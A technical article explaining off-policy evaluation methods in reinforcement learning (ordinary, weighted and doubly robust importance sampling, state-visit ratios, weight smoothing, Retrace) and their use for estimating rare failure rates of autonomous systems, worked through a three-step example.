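# Off-policy evaluation with importance weights: Retrace, V-trace, importance resampling and the estimation of rare failures

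## The problem: judging one policy from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how well one policy, or way of making decisions, would perform, using records of decisions made under another. A hospital may have records of the treatments its doctors chose and want to know how similar patients would fare under a new dosing rule. The operator of a recommender system may want to use logs from the old ranking to evaluate a new one before trying it on customers. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) lists medicine and recommender systems as applications, along with programme evaluation. In each case, the records show the results of the old policy's choices, in the proportions in which it made them, so a plain average of those results describes how the old policy performed.

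The basic remedy is to give a record more weight if the new rule would have made those choices more often than the old one did, and less weight if it would have made them less often. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and they also use it to estimate small probabilities. In that case, the analyst chooses a sampling distribution that makes the rare event occur often, then uses the weights to correct for its inflated frequency. Both uses are relevant when someone has to estimate how often an autonomous system fails and failures are too rare to wait for. Retrace, V-trace and importance resampling, three methods from reinforcement learning, all start from the same weights but differ in how they limit the variance those weights introduce.

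### States, actions and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards. An agent and an environment interact in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a numerical reward rₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁. (Some texts give this reward the index t + 1.) The whole sequence is called a run, or trajectory. The standard textbook treatment, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), stresses that these terms apply broadly. An action may be a voltage applied to the motor of a robot arm or a decision about going to graduate school.

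The environment is described by probabilities p(s′, r | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given the present state s and action a. In a Markov decision process, these probabilities depend on nothing earlier than s and a. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state more than on the world, since the state has to contain everything in the past that affects the future.

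A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s.

A three-step example can show nearly everything that follows. An agent acts three times, each time either safely or riskily, and the run fails only if all three actions are risky. For instance, a maintenance agent could skip a check at each of three stages, where any single check would catch the fault. The policy of interest, π, acts riskily with probability 0.01 at every step, regardless of what happened before. Its failure rate is therefore 0.01³, or one in a million.

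The state in this example is the list of actions so far. It is empty at the start, R after one risky action and RR after two, and lists that contain a safe action are states too. The agent has to choose an action in seven of these states. The step number alone would not have the Markov property, because at the third step it doesn't determine whether a risky action completes a failure or does no harm.

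### Values, and a failure rate as one of them

The return G of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. In a process that never stops, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. If every run ends, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the total reward.

The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The action-value function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that takes any action a in state s and then follows π. Vπ(s) is the average of Qπ(s, a) over actions, weighted by their probabilities π(a | s).

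Suppose the reward is a failure indicator, which is 1 at the end of a run that contained a failure and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the return of a run is then either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of a failure. The value of the start state under π is therefore π's failure rate, and any method for estimating values can also estimate failure rates.

Sutton and Barto use the same device for a random walk along five positions, which gives a reward of 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left. The values of the five positions are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, which are the chances of leaving on the right. In the safety literature, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the probability of failure as the expected value of an indicator that the trajectory violates the safety specification.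 *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames research centre, uses the same definition.

For the value to equal the probability of failure, the indicator must give a reward only once per run, however many times the run goes wrong. Otherwise the value is the expected number of failures. The rewards must also be undiscounted, because with γ = 0.99 a failure at the third step of the example would count as 0.9801 of a failure.

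We can compute the values in the three-step example by working backwards from the end. In state RR, one more risky action completes the failure, so Qπ(RR, risky) = 1, Qπ(RR, safe) = 0, and Vπ(RR) = 0.01. One step earlier, Vπ(R) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the value at the start is 0.000001. Every state whose list contains a safe action has value 0.

This backwards calculation is an instance of a general rule, the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Learning methods exploit the rule by measuring how far an estimate V departs from it on each observed step. The departure is the temporal-difference error:

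δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The first two terms are a new estimate of the state's value that uses one more step of data, and the last term is the old estimate. After each step, the simplest learning rule adds a small multiple of δₜ to V(sₜ). A final state has value 0 by convention.

Suppose V already holds the true values for π, and the agent is in state RR. A risky action gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a safe one gives δ = −0.01. Under π, the risky action has probability 0.01 and the safe action has probability 0.99, so the average δ is 0.01 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0, and the learning rule leaves the estimate unchanged on average. A value function with this property is a fixed point of the rule. If the rule converges, it converges to the fixed point, which is why we look for the fixed point of any modified rule.

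Sutton and Barto show that, as long as V does not change during a run, the discounted errors along it add up to the return minus the first estimate: G − V(s₀) = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …. For the failing run in the example, the three errors are 0.000099, 0.0099 and 0.99. They sum to 0.999999, which is the return of 1 minus the start value of one in a million. A method can therefore work with single errors and still recover everything that the complete return contains. It can also pass back only part of each later error, as Retrace and V-trace do.

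### What it costs to wait for failures

The obvious way to estimate π's failure rate p is to run π many times and count. Each of the n runs is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p, so a single run has variance p(1 − p) and the average of n independent runs has standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). What matters for a small rate is this error relative to p itself:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

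The product np is the expected number of failures in the sample. Precision thus depends almost entirely on how many failures the evaluator sees. A relative error of 10% requires about a hundred failures. If one run in a million fails, that means about 100 million runs of the three-step example. At one second per run on one machine, those runs would take more than three years, and halving the error would take four times as long.

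Smaller samples can give badly wrong estimates. With a million runs, the evaluator expects one failure, but has a 37% chance of seeing none and reporting a rate of zero, and about a 26% chance of seeing two or more and reporting at least double the true rate.

A sample without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate p. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is very close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand runs without a failure therefore support the claim that the rate is below 0.3%, but no stronger claim at that level. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, and a system whose true rate is exactly one in a million would have only a 5% chance of completing them all successfully. The bound also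 assumes that the test conditions match those of actual use.

The same arithmetic applies to real systems, where each run is more expensive. Corso and colleagues point out that safety validation often comes late in development, when the system is mature and failures can be extremely rare, so random search for them can be inefficient or intractable. According to *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, statistically validating self-driving cars on real roads would take billions of miles of driving and expose the public to danger in the meantime. Simulation removes the danger and some of the expense, but it does not change the factor 1/√(np). Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that direct sampling is often impractical for autonomous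 systems for this reason.

### Changing the policy and correcting for the change

An evaluator who controls the test can make the agent act riskily more often. In the three-step example, if a second policy, μ, acts riskily with probability 0.5 at every step, one run in eight fails, and collecting a hundred failures takes about 800 runs. The raw failure rate of 0.125 is useless as an estimate for π because it is 125,000 times too high.

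*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) gave the two policies the names that most of the field now uses. The target policy, π, is the one being evaluated. The behaviour policy, μ, chose the actions in the data. Other authors call them the "evaluation policy" and the "logging policy", respectively. If the two are the same, the evaluation is on-policy and a plain average suffices.

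The correction starts from the importance ratio, the probability of the action under π divided by its probability under μ in the same state:

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

In the example, a risky action has a ratio of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a safe one has a ratio of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The trajectory weight W is the product of the ratios along a run, so a run of three risky actions has W = 0.02³ = 0.000008.

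That this product is the right weight follows from writing out the probability of a complete run h under π:

Pπ(h) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁, r₀ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂, r₁ | s₁, a₁) × …

The probability of the same run under μ has μ in place of π and is otherwise identical. Dividing one by the other, the chance of the start state cancels, and so does every factor that describes the environment. Only the action probabilities remain, and their quotient is W. Hence, summing over all possible runs,

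Eμ[W·G] = Σ Pμ(h) × (Pπ(h)/Pμ(h)) × G(h) = Σ Pπ(h) × G(h) = Eπ[G]

where Eμ and Eπ denote averages over runs of μ and of π. The average of W times the return, over runs of μ, equals the average return of π. An evaluator can therefore run μ, multiply each return by its weight, and take the mean. This estimate is unbiased: its expected value is the true one for any number of runs. There are variants that normalise the weights or weight each reward separately, and they rest on the same identity.

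The eight possible runs of the example fall into four kinds, which makes the identity easy to check.

| Risky actions in the run | Number of such runs | Probability of each under π | Probability of each under μ | Weight W | Return G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.970299 | 0.125 | 7.762392 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.009801 | 0.125 | 0.078408 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.000099 | 0.125 | 0.000792 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.125 | 0.000008 | 1 |

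Only the last row has a return other than 0, and it contributes 0.125 × 0.000008, which is one in a million, as it should be. The weights average exactly 1 under μ, which is the same identity applied to a "return" of 1 for every run. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that importance weights give unbiased estimates of any function of a run or of its first few steps.

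The same correction works on a single temporal-difference error. In state RR, μ takes the two actions equally often, so when the estimates equal the true values for π, the average error is 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.49. Uncorrected learning would raise the estimate to 0.5, μ's value for that state. Multiplying each error by the ratio of its action changes the average to 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 1.98 × 0.01 = 0, so π's value is again a fixed point.

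The discussion so far covers only the average of W·G, not how much W·G varies around it from run to run. Owen (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance.

### What the evaluator has to know

This cancellation makes the method usable outside toy problems. Nobody can write down the probabilities with which other drivers brake or patients recover, but the evaluator does not need them, because they contribute the same factors to a run's probability under either policy. The cancellation does require both policies to face the same environment. If the data come from a simulator with better brakes or more obedient pedestrians than the setting in which π will operate, the environment factors no longer match, and W lacks a correction that the evaluator cannot compute from the action probabilities.

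The action probabilities, by contrast, are needed. Those for π are usually easy to get, since the evaluator has the policy and can compute its probabilities in the recorded states without running it. Whether those for μ are available depends on how the data were recorded. A test harness can log the probability of every action, but a hospital has no record of how likely its doctors were to choose each treatment. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends estimating an unknown behaviour policy from the data and using the estimate instead. That is reasonable for short runs, but W is a product, so errors in its ratios compound. If every ratio is 10% too high, the weight is a third too high after three steps and almost 14,000 times its correct value after a hundred.

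The derivation divides by Pμ(h), so μ must be able to produce every run that contributes to the expectation under π. This support condition is stated in different strengths. Precup and colleagues require a "soft" behaviour policy, one that gives every action some probability in every state. Sutton and Barto require only that μ sometimes takes any action that π sometimes takes, and they allow π to be deterministic. Thomas and Brunskill make the same assumption and show that it implies μ can produce any partial run that π can.

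For a failure rate even this is more than necessary, since runs with a return of 0 add nothing to the sum whether or not they occur. A behaviour policy that always acts riskily never takes the safe action that π prefers 99% of the time, but each of its runs fails and has a weight of 0.01³, so the estimate is exactly right after a single run. The same data would give an estimate of 0 for how often π takes exactly one risky action, when the true answer is about 3%.

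The violation is dangerous when μ cannot take the actions that make the evaluated policy fail. For example, μ might act riskily half the time but never directly after two risky actions, perhaps because a safety filter intervenes. No run ever fails, so the estimate and its computed standard error are both 0 after any number of runs, which looks like a precise measurement of a very safe system. No statistic computed from the returns will reveal the mistake, so the evaluator has to confirm from how μ was built that it could have taken the failing actions.

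In theory, choosing all actions with equal probability would solve the problem. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* points out that running such a policy can be ethically or financially prohibitive when some actions are harmful. Assigning doses at random in a hospital would be one example. The ethical objection doesn't apply in a simulator, so the evaluator can use a behaviour policy that would be too dangerous to try on patients or public roads.

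## The basic estimators and why their variance grows

Multiplying each return G by its trajectory weight W gives the right answer on average. The number of runs needed for an accurate estimate depends on how much the product W·G varies between runs, and most off-policy estimators are designed to reduce that variation.

### Ordinary importance sampling

The ordinary importance sampling estimator is the plain average of the weighted returns over n runs:

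V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ WᵢGᵢ

Its variance is (Eμ[W²G²] − V²)/n, where V is the true value. In the three-step example, W·G equals 0.000008 in the one run in eight that fails and 0 in the others. The mean square is 0.125 × 0.000008² = 8 × 10⁻¹². Subtracting the square of the mean, 10⁻¹², leaves a variance of 7 × 10⁻¹² per run. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a standard error of 10⁻⁷, or a variance of 10⁻¹⁴, so the evaluator needs about 700 runs. Reaching the same accuracy by running π would take about 100 million runs.

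About 88 of the 700 runs will fail, which is close to the hundred failures that plain counting requires for the same precision. The evaluator needs far fewer runs because one in eight fails, instead of one in a million. A similar number of failures is enough because all failing runs here have the same weight. If their weights differed, W·G would also vary among the failures, and the evaluator would need more of them.

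### Weighting each reward separately

An agent's later actions cannot change a reward it has already received, yet W multiplies every reward by the ratios of all the actions in the run. Precup and colleagues proposed weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ(ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ)rₜ

where the ratios and rewards in the inner sum come from run i. They proved that this per-decision estimator is also unbiased. Under μ, the ratio at any step averages 1 whatever happened earlier, so leaving out the later ratios removes noise without changing the expected value.

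In the three-step example, the only reward comes after the last action, so the ordinary and per-decision estimators are identical. Suppose instead that the run continued for ten more steps after a failure, with the same two policies and no further reward. The squared ratio at each step averages 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 1.98² = 1.96, so ten steps multiply the mean square of W·G by about 840. The ordinary estimator would then need about 670,000 runs, while the per-decision estimator would still need 700. Evaluators can get the same reduction with the ordinary estimator if they stop multiplying the weight once a failure occurs.

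### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

V̂ = Σᵢ WᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ

The result is a weighted average of the observed returns, so it always lies within their range. The estimator is biased. With a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that run's return, so in the example its expected value would be 0.125, the failure rate of μ. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the data grow.

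Practitioners often accept the weighted estimator's bias in exchange for lower variance. Precup and colleagues explain that an unlikely event with a very large weight shifts the ordinary estimate a great deal. In the weighted estimate, that weight also appears in the denominator, which dampens the effect. They compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time, and the behaviour policy chose it either 50% or 20% of the time. The ordinary estimator was slow and had high variance, and the weighted one did much better.

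For a rare failure, the weighted estimator can have higher variance than the ordinary one. For large n, its variance is approximately Eμ[W²(G − V)²]/n. Failing runs contribute 8 × 10⁻¹² to this expectation, as before. The other runs, which contributed nothing to the ordinary estimator's mean square, now contribute V² times their squared weights. The run with three safe actions has W = 7.76, and the mean squared weight over all runs is 7.53, so the extra term is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹². The total is 1.55 × 10⁻¹¹ per run, about 2.2 times the variance of the ordinary form, and a 10% relative error takes about 1,550 runs instead of 700. The estimate is worse because the weighted form replaces n, the known expected value of the denominator, with a noisy sum.

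If the evaluator wanted π's success rate instead, the weighted estimate would be the better one for the same 700 runs. The return is then 1 for nearly every run that π would produce, so the ordinary estimate varies as much as the weights do. Its variance is about 6.5 per run, which gives a standard error of almost 0.1 after 700 runs, so the estimated success rate could easily be 1.05. The weighted estimate of the success rate is exactly 1 minus the weighted estimate of the failure rate, so both have the same variance, 1.55 × 10⁻¹¹ per run. Weighted importance sampling therefore helps most when returns are similar across runs and far from 0, as they often are in ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

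Precup and colleagues normalised the per-decision estimator by dividing the whole sum by the total of all its weights, and were surprised when this version performed poorly. One possible reason is that the denominator in their printed formula counts one weight for every step. If π and μ are the same policy, every reward is 1 and γ = 1, a ten-step run has a return of 10, but the formula gives 1. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by dividing the product ρ₀…ρₜ at each step t by the average of that product over all runs. Their version gives 10 in the same example. They describe it as the most practical point estimate in the importance sampling family.

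### Adding an estimate of the values

Regression avoids the weights altogether. An analyst fits a model of the environment to the data, or fits Q directly, and computes π's value from the result. These direct methods have low variance, but the estimate is biased if the fitted function cannot represent the true one. Jiang and Li stress that the size of this bias is hard to judge from the data.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression estimate and uses importance ratios only to correct its errors. For a single decision it is

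V̂(s) + ρ(r − R̂(s, a))

where R̂ is the predicted reward and V̂(s) is the average prediction over π's actions. Jiang and Li extended this from one decision to a whole run. They set D to 0 after the last step and work backwards:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The estimate is the average of D₀ over the runs. It is unbiased even if Q̂ is inaccurate, because ρQ̂ has expected value V̂ under μ, so the two terms cancel in expectation. For this to hold, Q̂ must be fitted on separate or held-out data. The target policy must not come from the evaluation data either, as with importance sampling. Setting Q̂ to 0 everywhere gives the per-decision estimator.

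If Q̂ holds the true values in the three-step example, every run gives the exact answer. In state RR, a risky action gives 0.01 + 0.02 × (1 − 1) and a safe one gives 0.01 + 1.98 × (0 − 0). Both equal the true value of 0.01, and the same happens at the earlier steps. If all the fitted values are half the true ones, D₀ is the average of the true failure rate and the per-decision estimate, so its variance is a quarter of the per-decision estimate's and 175 runs are enough. Fitted values three times the true ones, which a regression can produce if nothing keeps them below 1, would make the variance four times the per-decision estimate's and require 2,800 runs, so a sufficiently bad model is worse than no model.

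These figures overstate the method's benefit because the example's environment is deterministic. Jiang and Li's formula splits the variance at each step into parts due to transitions, actions and rewards, and Q̂ affects only the part due to actions. The variance from rewards and transitions remains and is multiplied by squared ratios, so even a perfect Q̂ can leave a large variance when the environment is noisy.

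The name "doubly robust" refers to a different benefit. When the evaluator has to estimate both the ratios and the values, the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if either the ratio model or the value model is correctly specified.

Thomas and Brunskill modified the estimator in two ways. Their weighted doubly robust estimator normalises the weights, as weighted importance sampling does. Their other method, MAGIC, uses weights for the early part of a run and regression for the rest, and chooses the best combination of several switching points. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Voloshin, Le and colleagues, found in experiments that the weighted version often outperformed the unweighted one, and that MAGIC often outperformed both.

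### How variance grows with the length of a run

If the ratios at different steps are independent, the mean square of the trajectory weight is the product of their mean squares:

Eμ[W²] = (Eμ[ρ²])ᵀ for a run of T steps

The ratio always has mean 1, so its mean square is at least 1, and is greater than 1 whenever the two policies differ. Even a small difference produces a large variance over many steps. Suppose that at each step μ chooses between two actions with equal probability, while π chooses one of them about 61% of the time. The ratios are then roughly 1.22 and 0.78, with a mean square of 1.05. After 200 steps, the mean squared weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the returns are all close to 1, ordinary importance sampling needs about 1.7 million runs to reach a 10% relative error.

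Most of those runs have very little weight. The median run contains a hundred of each action, and its weight is (1.22 × 0.78)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The average can equal 1 only because a few runs have very large weights. A modest sample usually contains none of them, so the estimate and the variance computed from the sample are both typically too low.

Variance grows with both the length of the runs and the difference between the policies, and Voloshin and colleagues tested which matters more. They measured mismatch as the largest ratio between the policies' action probabilities, raised to the power of the run length T, and increased it by the same amount in two ways. Lengthening the runs made the estimates about ten times less accurate, while making the policies more different made them about a hundred times less accurate. Variance can therefore be a serious problem even when the runs are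 short.

The mean squared weight over all runs can be a poor guide to the variance of a failure-rate estimate. In the three-step example it is 7.53, mostly from safe runs, but the ordinary estimator's variance is only 7 × 10⁻¹². The number of runs needed for a given relative precision depends on how often μ fails and how much the weights vary among failing runs. It still grows with length if failure requires a long series of risky actions. With the same two policies and a failure that takes ten risky actions in a row, μ fails in only one run in 1,024, and 10% precision requires about 100,000 runs.

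### Ratios of state visits

Liu and co-workers proposed a way around the long product in 2018. A product of ratios corrects for how likely π was to take the whole path to a state, but the next reward depends only on the state and the action. It is enough to know how much more often π visits that state than μ does. Let dπ(s) be the share of its time that π spends in state s, and dμ(s) the corresponding share for μ. The average reward per step under π is then

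Eμ[(dπ(s)/dμ(s)) × ρ × r]

where the average runs over the individual steps in μ's data. Two factors replace the product of up to T ratios. In the coin-tossing case, if the actions do not affect which state comes next, both policies visit every state equally often. The first factor is 1, and the mean squared weight is 1.05 instead of 17,000.

The benefit comes from pooling the different paths that lead to the same state. The three-step example has nothing to pool because only one path leads to RR. π reaches RR with probability 0.0001 and μ with probability 0.25, so the ratio of these probabilities is 0.0004, the same as the product of the two action ratios. Pooling can help more with a failure that develops in many ways, such as a vehicle drifting too close to another, provided that the state description treats those histories as the same.

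The drawback is that the evaluator has to estimate the visit ratio. The estimate relies on a balance condition, which requires the time π spends in a state to match the rate at which π enters it from other states, plus the share of runs that start there. In a large state space, the evaluator must choose a family of functions to represent the ratio, and a poor choice introduces bias. Voloshin and colleagues found the method highly competitive for long runs and large policy mismatch when the states could be listed in a table. When the states were images, the kernel, a similarity function the method needs, was difficult to choose, and the method could underperform other direct methods. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the visit ratio with a value estimate, so that the result can be accurate if either is.

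*Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues) takes the pooling further for problems with a single decision. It weights each outcome y by its probability under π divided by its probability under μ, which equals the average importance ratio among all cases with that outcome. If the action has no effect on the outcome, this weight is 1, even though the ordinary ratios may vary wildly. The paper proves that, with known weights, the variance is never higher than that of ordinary importance sampling. However, the method can improve little when the outcome is a failure indicator. If an evaluator estimates the weight for "failure" by averaging the weights of the failing runs, and then applies it to those same runs, the result is exactly the ordinary estimate.

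### Smoothing the weights

An evaluator can also reduce the largest weights and accept some bias. The simplest way is to cap them, and Retrace and V-trace apply caps to the ratios at individual steps. In 2025, Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, studied a smoother correction that takes a power mean of each weight and 1:

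W̃ = ((1 − λ)Wˢ + λ)^(1/s)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction and s sets its shape. With s = −1 this becomes W/(1 − λ + λW), which never exceeds 1/λ. For λ = 0.1, a weight of 1,000 shrinks to about 9.9, while a weight of 1 stays the same. Unlike a cap, the formula is smooth, which helps methods that learn π by following a gradient.

The smoothed estimator is meant to reduce the chance of a very large error. Metelli and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any estimator has an error on the order of √(M log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ, where M is the mean squared weight and the returns are of order 1. Their guarantee for ordinary importance sampling is only on the order of √(M/(δn)), which is about 12 times as large when δ is one in a thousand, ignoring constants. They show that the ordinary and weighted estimators do have this slower rate, because the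 weights have heavy tails. With suitable λ and s, and enough data, the smoothed estimator achieves the better rate. They tested it on synthetic data and on problems with a single decision, so its behaviour on long runs is still unknown.

When failures are rare, the correction can bias the estimate without reducing its relative sampling error. In the three-step example, smoothing with λ = 0.1 and s = −1 pulls every weight towards 1. This raises the failing weight from 0.000008 to about 0.0000089, so the estimated failure rate is 11% too high on average. The relative sampling error stays the same because the large weights that smoothing reduces all belong to runs with a return of 0.

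### Estimating the behaviour policy

If nobody recorded μ's action probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate them. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using estimated probabilities often gives a better result than using the true ones, provided that the evaluator estimates μ from the same runs used for the evaluation.

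The reason is that a finite sample rarely matches μ's probabilities exactly. If μ tosses a fair coin but 60% of the tosses in the data are heads, dividing by the true probability of 0.5 gives heads too much total weight. Dividing by the observed frequency of 0.6 removes the excess.

In the three-step example, suppose k of n runs fail. The observed frequencies of a risky action at the start, in R and in RR multiply to k/n, so each failing run gets the weight 0.000001/(k/n). Adding up the k weights and dividing by n gives exactly one in a million if at least one run fails, and 0 otherwise. The chance of no failure in 35 runs is (7/8)³⁵, or just under 1%, which gives a relative error of about 10%. Thirty-five runs with the estimated probabilities therefore match the precision of 700 runs with the true ones. The small chance of an estimate of 0 also introduces a bias. Hanna and colleagues prove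 that the method is biased but consistent, provided that the family of policies they fit includes the true μ.

A twentyfold saving will be harder to get in real systems. The environment in the example is deterministic, so one failing run shows that its sequence of actions always fails, and π's known probabilities give the chance that π takes that sequence. Estimating μ corrects only for randomness in the choice of actions, not for randomness in how the environment responds.

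Hanna and colleagues tested the method on problems ranging from a 4 × 4 grid to simulated robots. On the grid, it reduced the error of the ordinary, weighted and weighted doubly robust estimators. In a problem with continuous movements, it improved the ordinary and per-decision estimators but made little difference to the weighted one. For two simulated robots, they fitted μ with neural networks on batches of 400 runs. The error fell for both robots, but the drop was statistically significant for only one.

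Estimating μ from separate data removed the benefit. On the grid, the errors were larger than with the true probabilities when the sample was small, and came close to them only as the sample grew. Fitting μ too closely is also a risk. Training a network for longer on the same runs moved the estimates from too high to too low, because higher fitted probabilities for the observed actions mean smaller weights. The network that predicted held-out actions best did not always give the lowest error, so held-out prediction is not a reliable way to choose a network.

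Historical records raise a further problem if people chose the actions, because a doctor, for example, may have responded to something about the patient that nobody wrote down. Estimating μ from the recorded states then cannot recover the doctor's actual action probabilities. Voloshin and colleagues list this confounding as an open problem.

### What the benchmarks found

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight environments, repeating each experiment ten times. No method was consistently best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the lowest error most often, but in only 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation, which repeatedly fits Q by regression to the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, did so in 23.7% on its own, and the state-visit method in 19%. Among the four pure importance sampling estimators, the weighted per-decision form tended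 to be best.

Combining weights with regression did not always improve on regression alone. The combined methods did worse in noisy environments, and with small samples when the evaluator had to estimate the behaviour policy μ. They did better when data were plentiful or when the regression model was badly wrong, for example because the recorded state omitted relevant information. In Enduro, a racing game with runs of 1,000 steps, none of the direct methods convincingly beat an uncorrected average of the returns in the behaviour data.

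Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, concentrated on robot control and did not supply μ's probabilities. They tested importance sampling with an estimated μ, weighted doubly robust estimation, fitted Q evaluation, learned models of the environment and two methods that estimate visit ratios. None came close to perfect accuracy. On a set of tasks with good data coverage and similar policies, regression and learned models clearly outperformed all the methods built on importance weights alone. On a harder set, fitted Q evaluation had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked policies better. On one group of maze tasks from that set, no method estimated the values well, and only importance sampling consistently ranked policies better than chance.

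An evaluator choosing between two versions of a system may need only their ranking, but an estimated failure rate has to be accurate in absolute terms. These benchmarks also differ from a planned safety test. Fu and colleagues worked with fixed datasets and unknown action probabilities, whereas an evaluator who chooses μ in a simulator can collect new data and knows the probabilities. Both benchmarks also scored methods on average returns, which a failure that occurs once in a million runs would hardly affect.

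## Retrace: learning action values with ratios cut at one

Retrace learns Qπ by passing errors back along a recorded run, multiplying them at each step by an importance ratio capped at 1. It falls between fitted Q evaluation, which looks one step ahead at a time and needs no importance weights, and ordinary importance sampling, which uses the whole run and so has the variance of a long product of ratios. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method along with a general formula that covers three of its predecessors.

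### The general operator

For action values, the temporal-difference error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γ Σ_b π(b | sₜ₊₁)Q(sₜ₊₁, b) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The sum averages the current estimates for the next state over π's actions, so the error doesn't depend on what μ does next. The general operator ℛ turns one table of estimates into another:

ℛQ(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Eμ[δ₀ + γc₁δ₁ + γ²c₁c₂δ₂ + …]

The expectation is over trajectories that start with action a in state s and then follow μ. Each trace coefficient c sets how much of the later errors passes back across one step, and the methods differ only in how they choose c.

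Setting cₜ = ρₜ, the full ratio, gives importance sampling. Applying ℛ once then yields Qπ exactly, whatever the starting Q. For one sampled run, the formula is the doubly robust estimate with the first action held fixed, and its variance can grow just as fast.

Setting cₜ to a constant λ between 0 and 1 avoids ratios altogether. *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can still converge to Qπ if the two policies are close enough for the chosen λ. The condition is λ < (1 − γ)/(γε), where ε is the largest value, over all states, of the summed absolute differences between the policies' action probabilities. In the three-step example ε is 0.98, so with γ = 0.99 convergence is guaranteed only for λ up to about 0.01.

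Tree-backup, which Precup and colleagues proposed in 2000, uses cₜ = λπ(aₜ | sₜ). It converges for any pair of policies and, like the constant, doesn't require μ's probabilities, so it works on records that lack them. But it shrinks errors even when π and μ are identical. If both choose between two actions with equal probability, each error is halved at every step, and after ten steps about a thousandth remains.

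Retrace uses

cₜ = λ min(1, ρₜ)

When the policies agree and λ = 1, every coefficient is 1, so Retrace does not cut the trace. When they disagree, the product of coefficients can shrink but never exceed 1. The coefficient is always at least as large as Tree-backup's, because dividing π(a | s) by a probability cannot make it smaller. Retrace also works with continuous actions, where it uses a ratio of densities, while Tree-backup has no continuous version.

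### One update, step by step

To update from a recorded run, the evaluator computes δ at every step from the current table, then works backwards:

Δₜ = δₜ + γcₜ₊₁Δₜ₊₁

Δ is 0 after the last step, and each Q(sₜ, aₜ) moves by a small multiple of Δₜ. The formula uses the next action's coefficient and leaves out the ratio for aₜ, because Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the value of an action the agent has already taken, and how likely either policy was to take it does not affect what follows. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of GPU code for these calculations, also uses the next action's coefficient. If a recording stops before the run ends, the library sets that coefficient to 0 because there is no next action to compute a ratio for.

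In a failing run of the three-step example, with λ = 1, no discounting and a table that starts at 0, the first two errors are 0 and the last is 1. Computed backwards, Δ is 1 for the third risky action, 0.02 for the second and 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 for the first. Under μ, one in four runs that begin with a risky action fails, so the average Δ for that first action is 0.0001. This is the action's true value under π, the probability of two more risky actions. A safe first action has value 0, so multiplying 0.0001 by the 0.01 probability that π starts with a risky action gives π's failure rate of one in a million.

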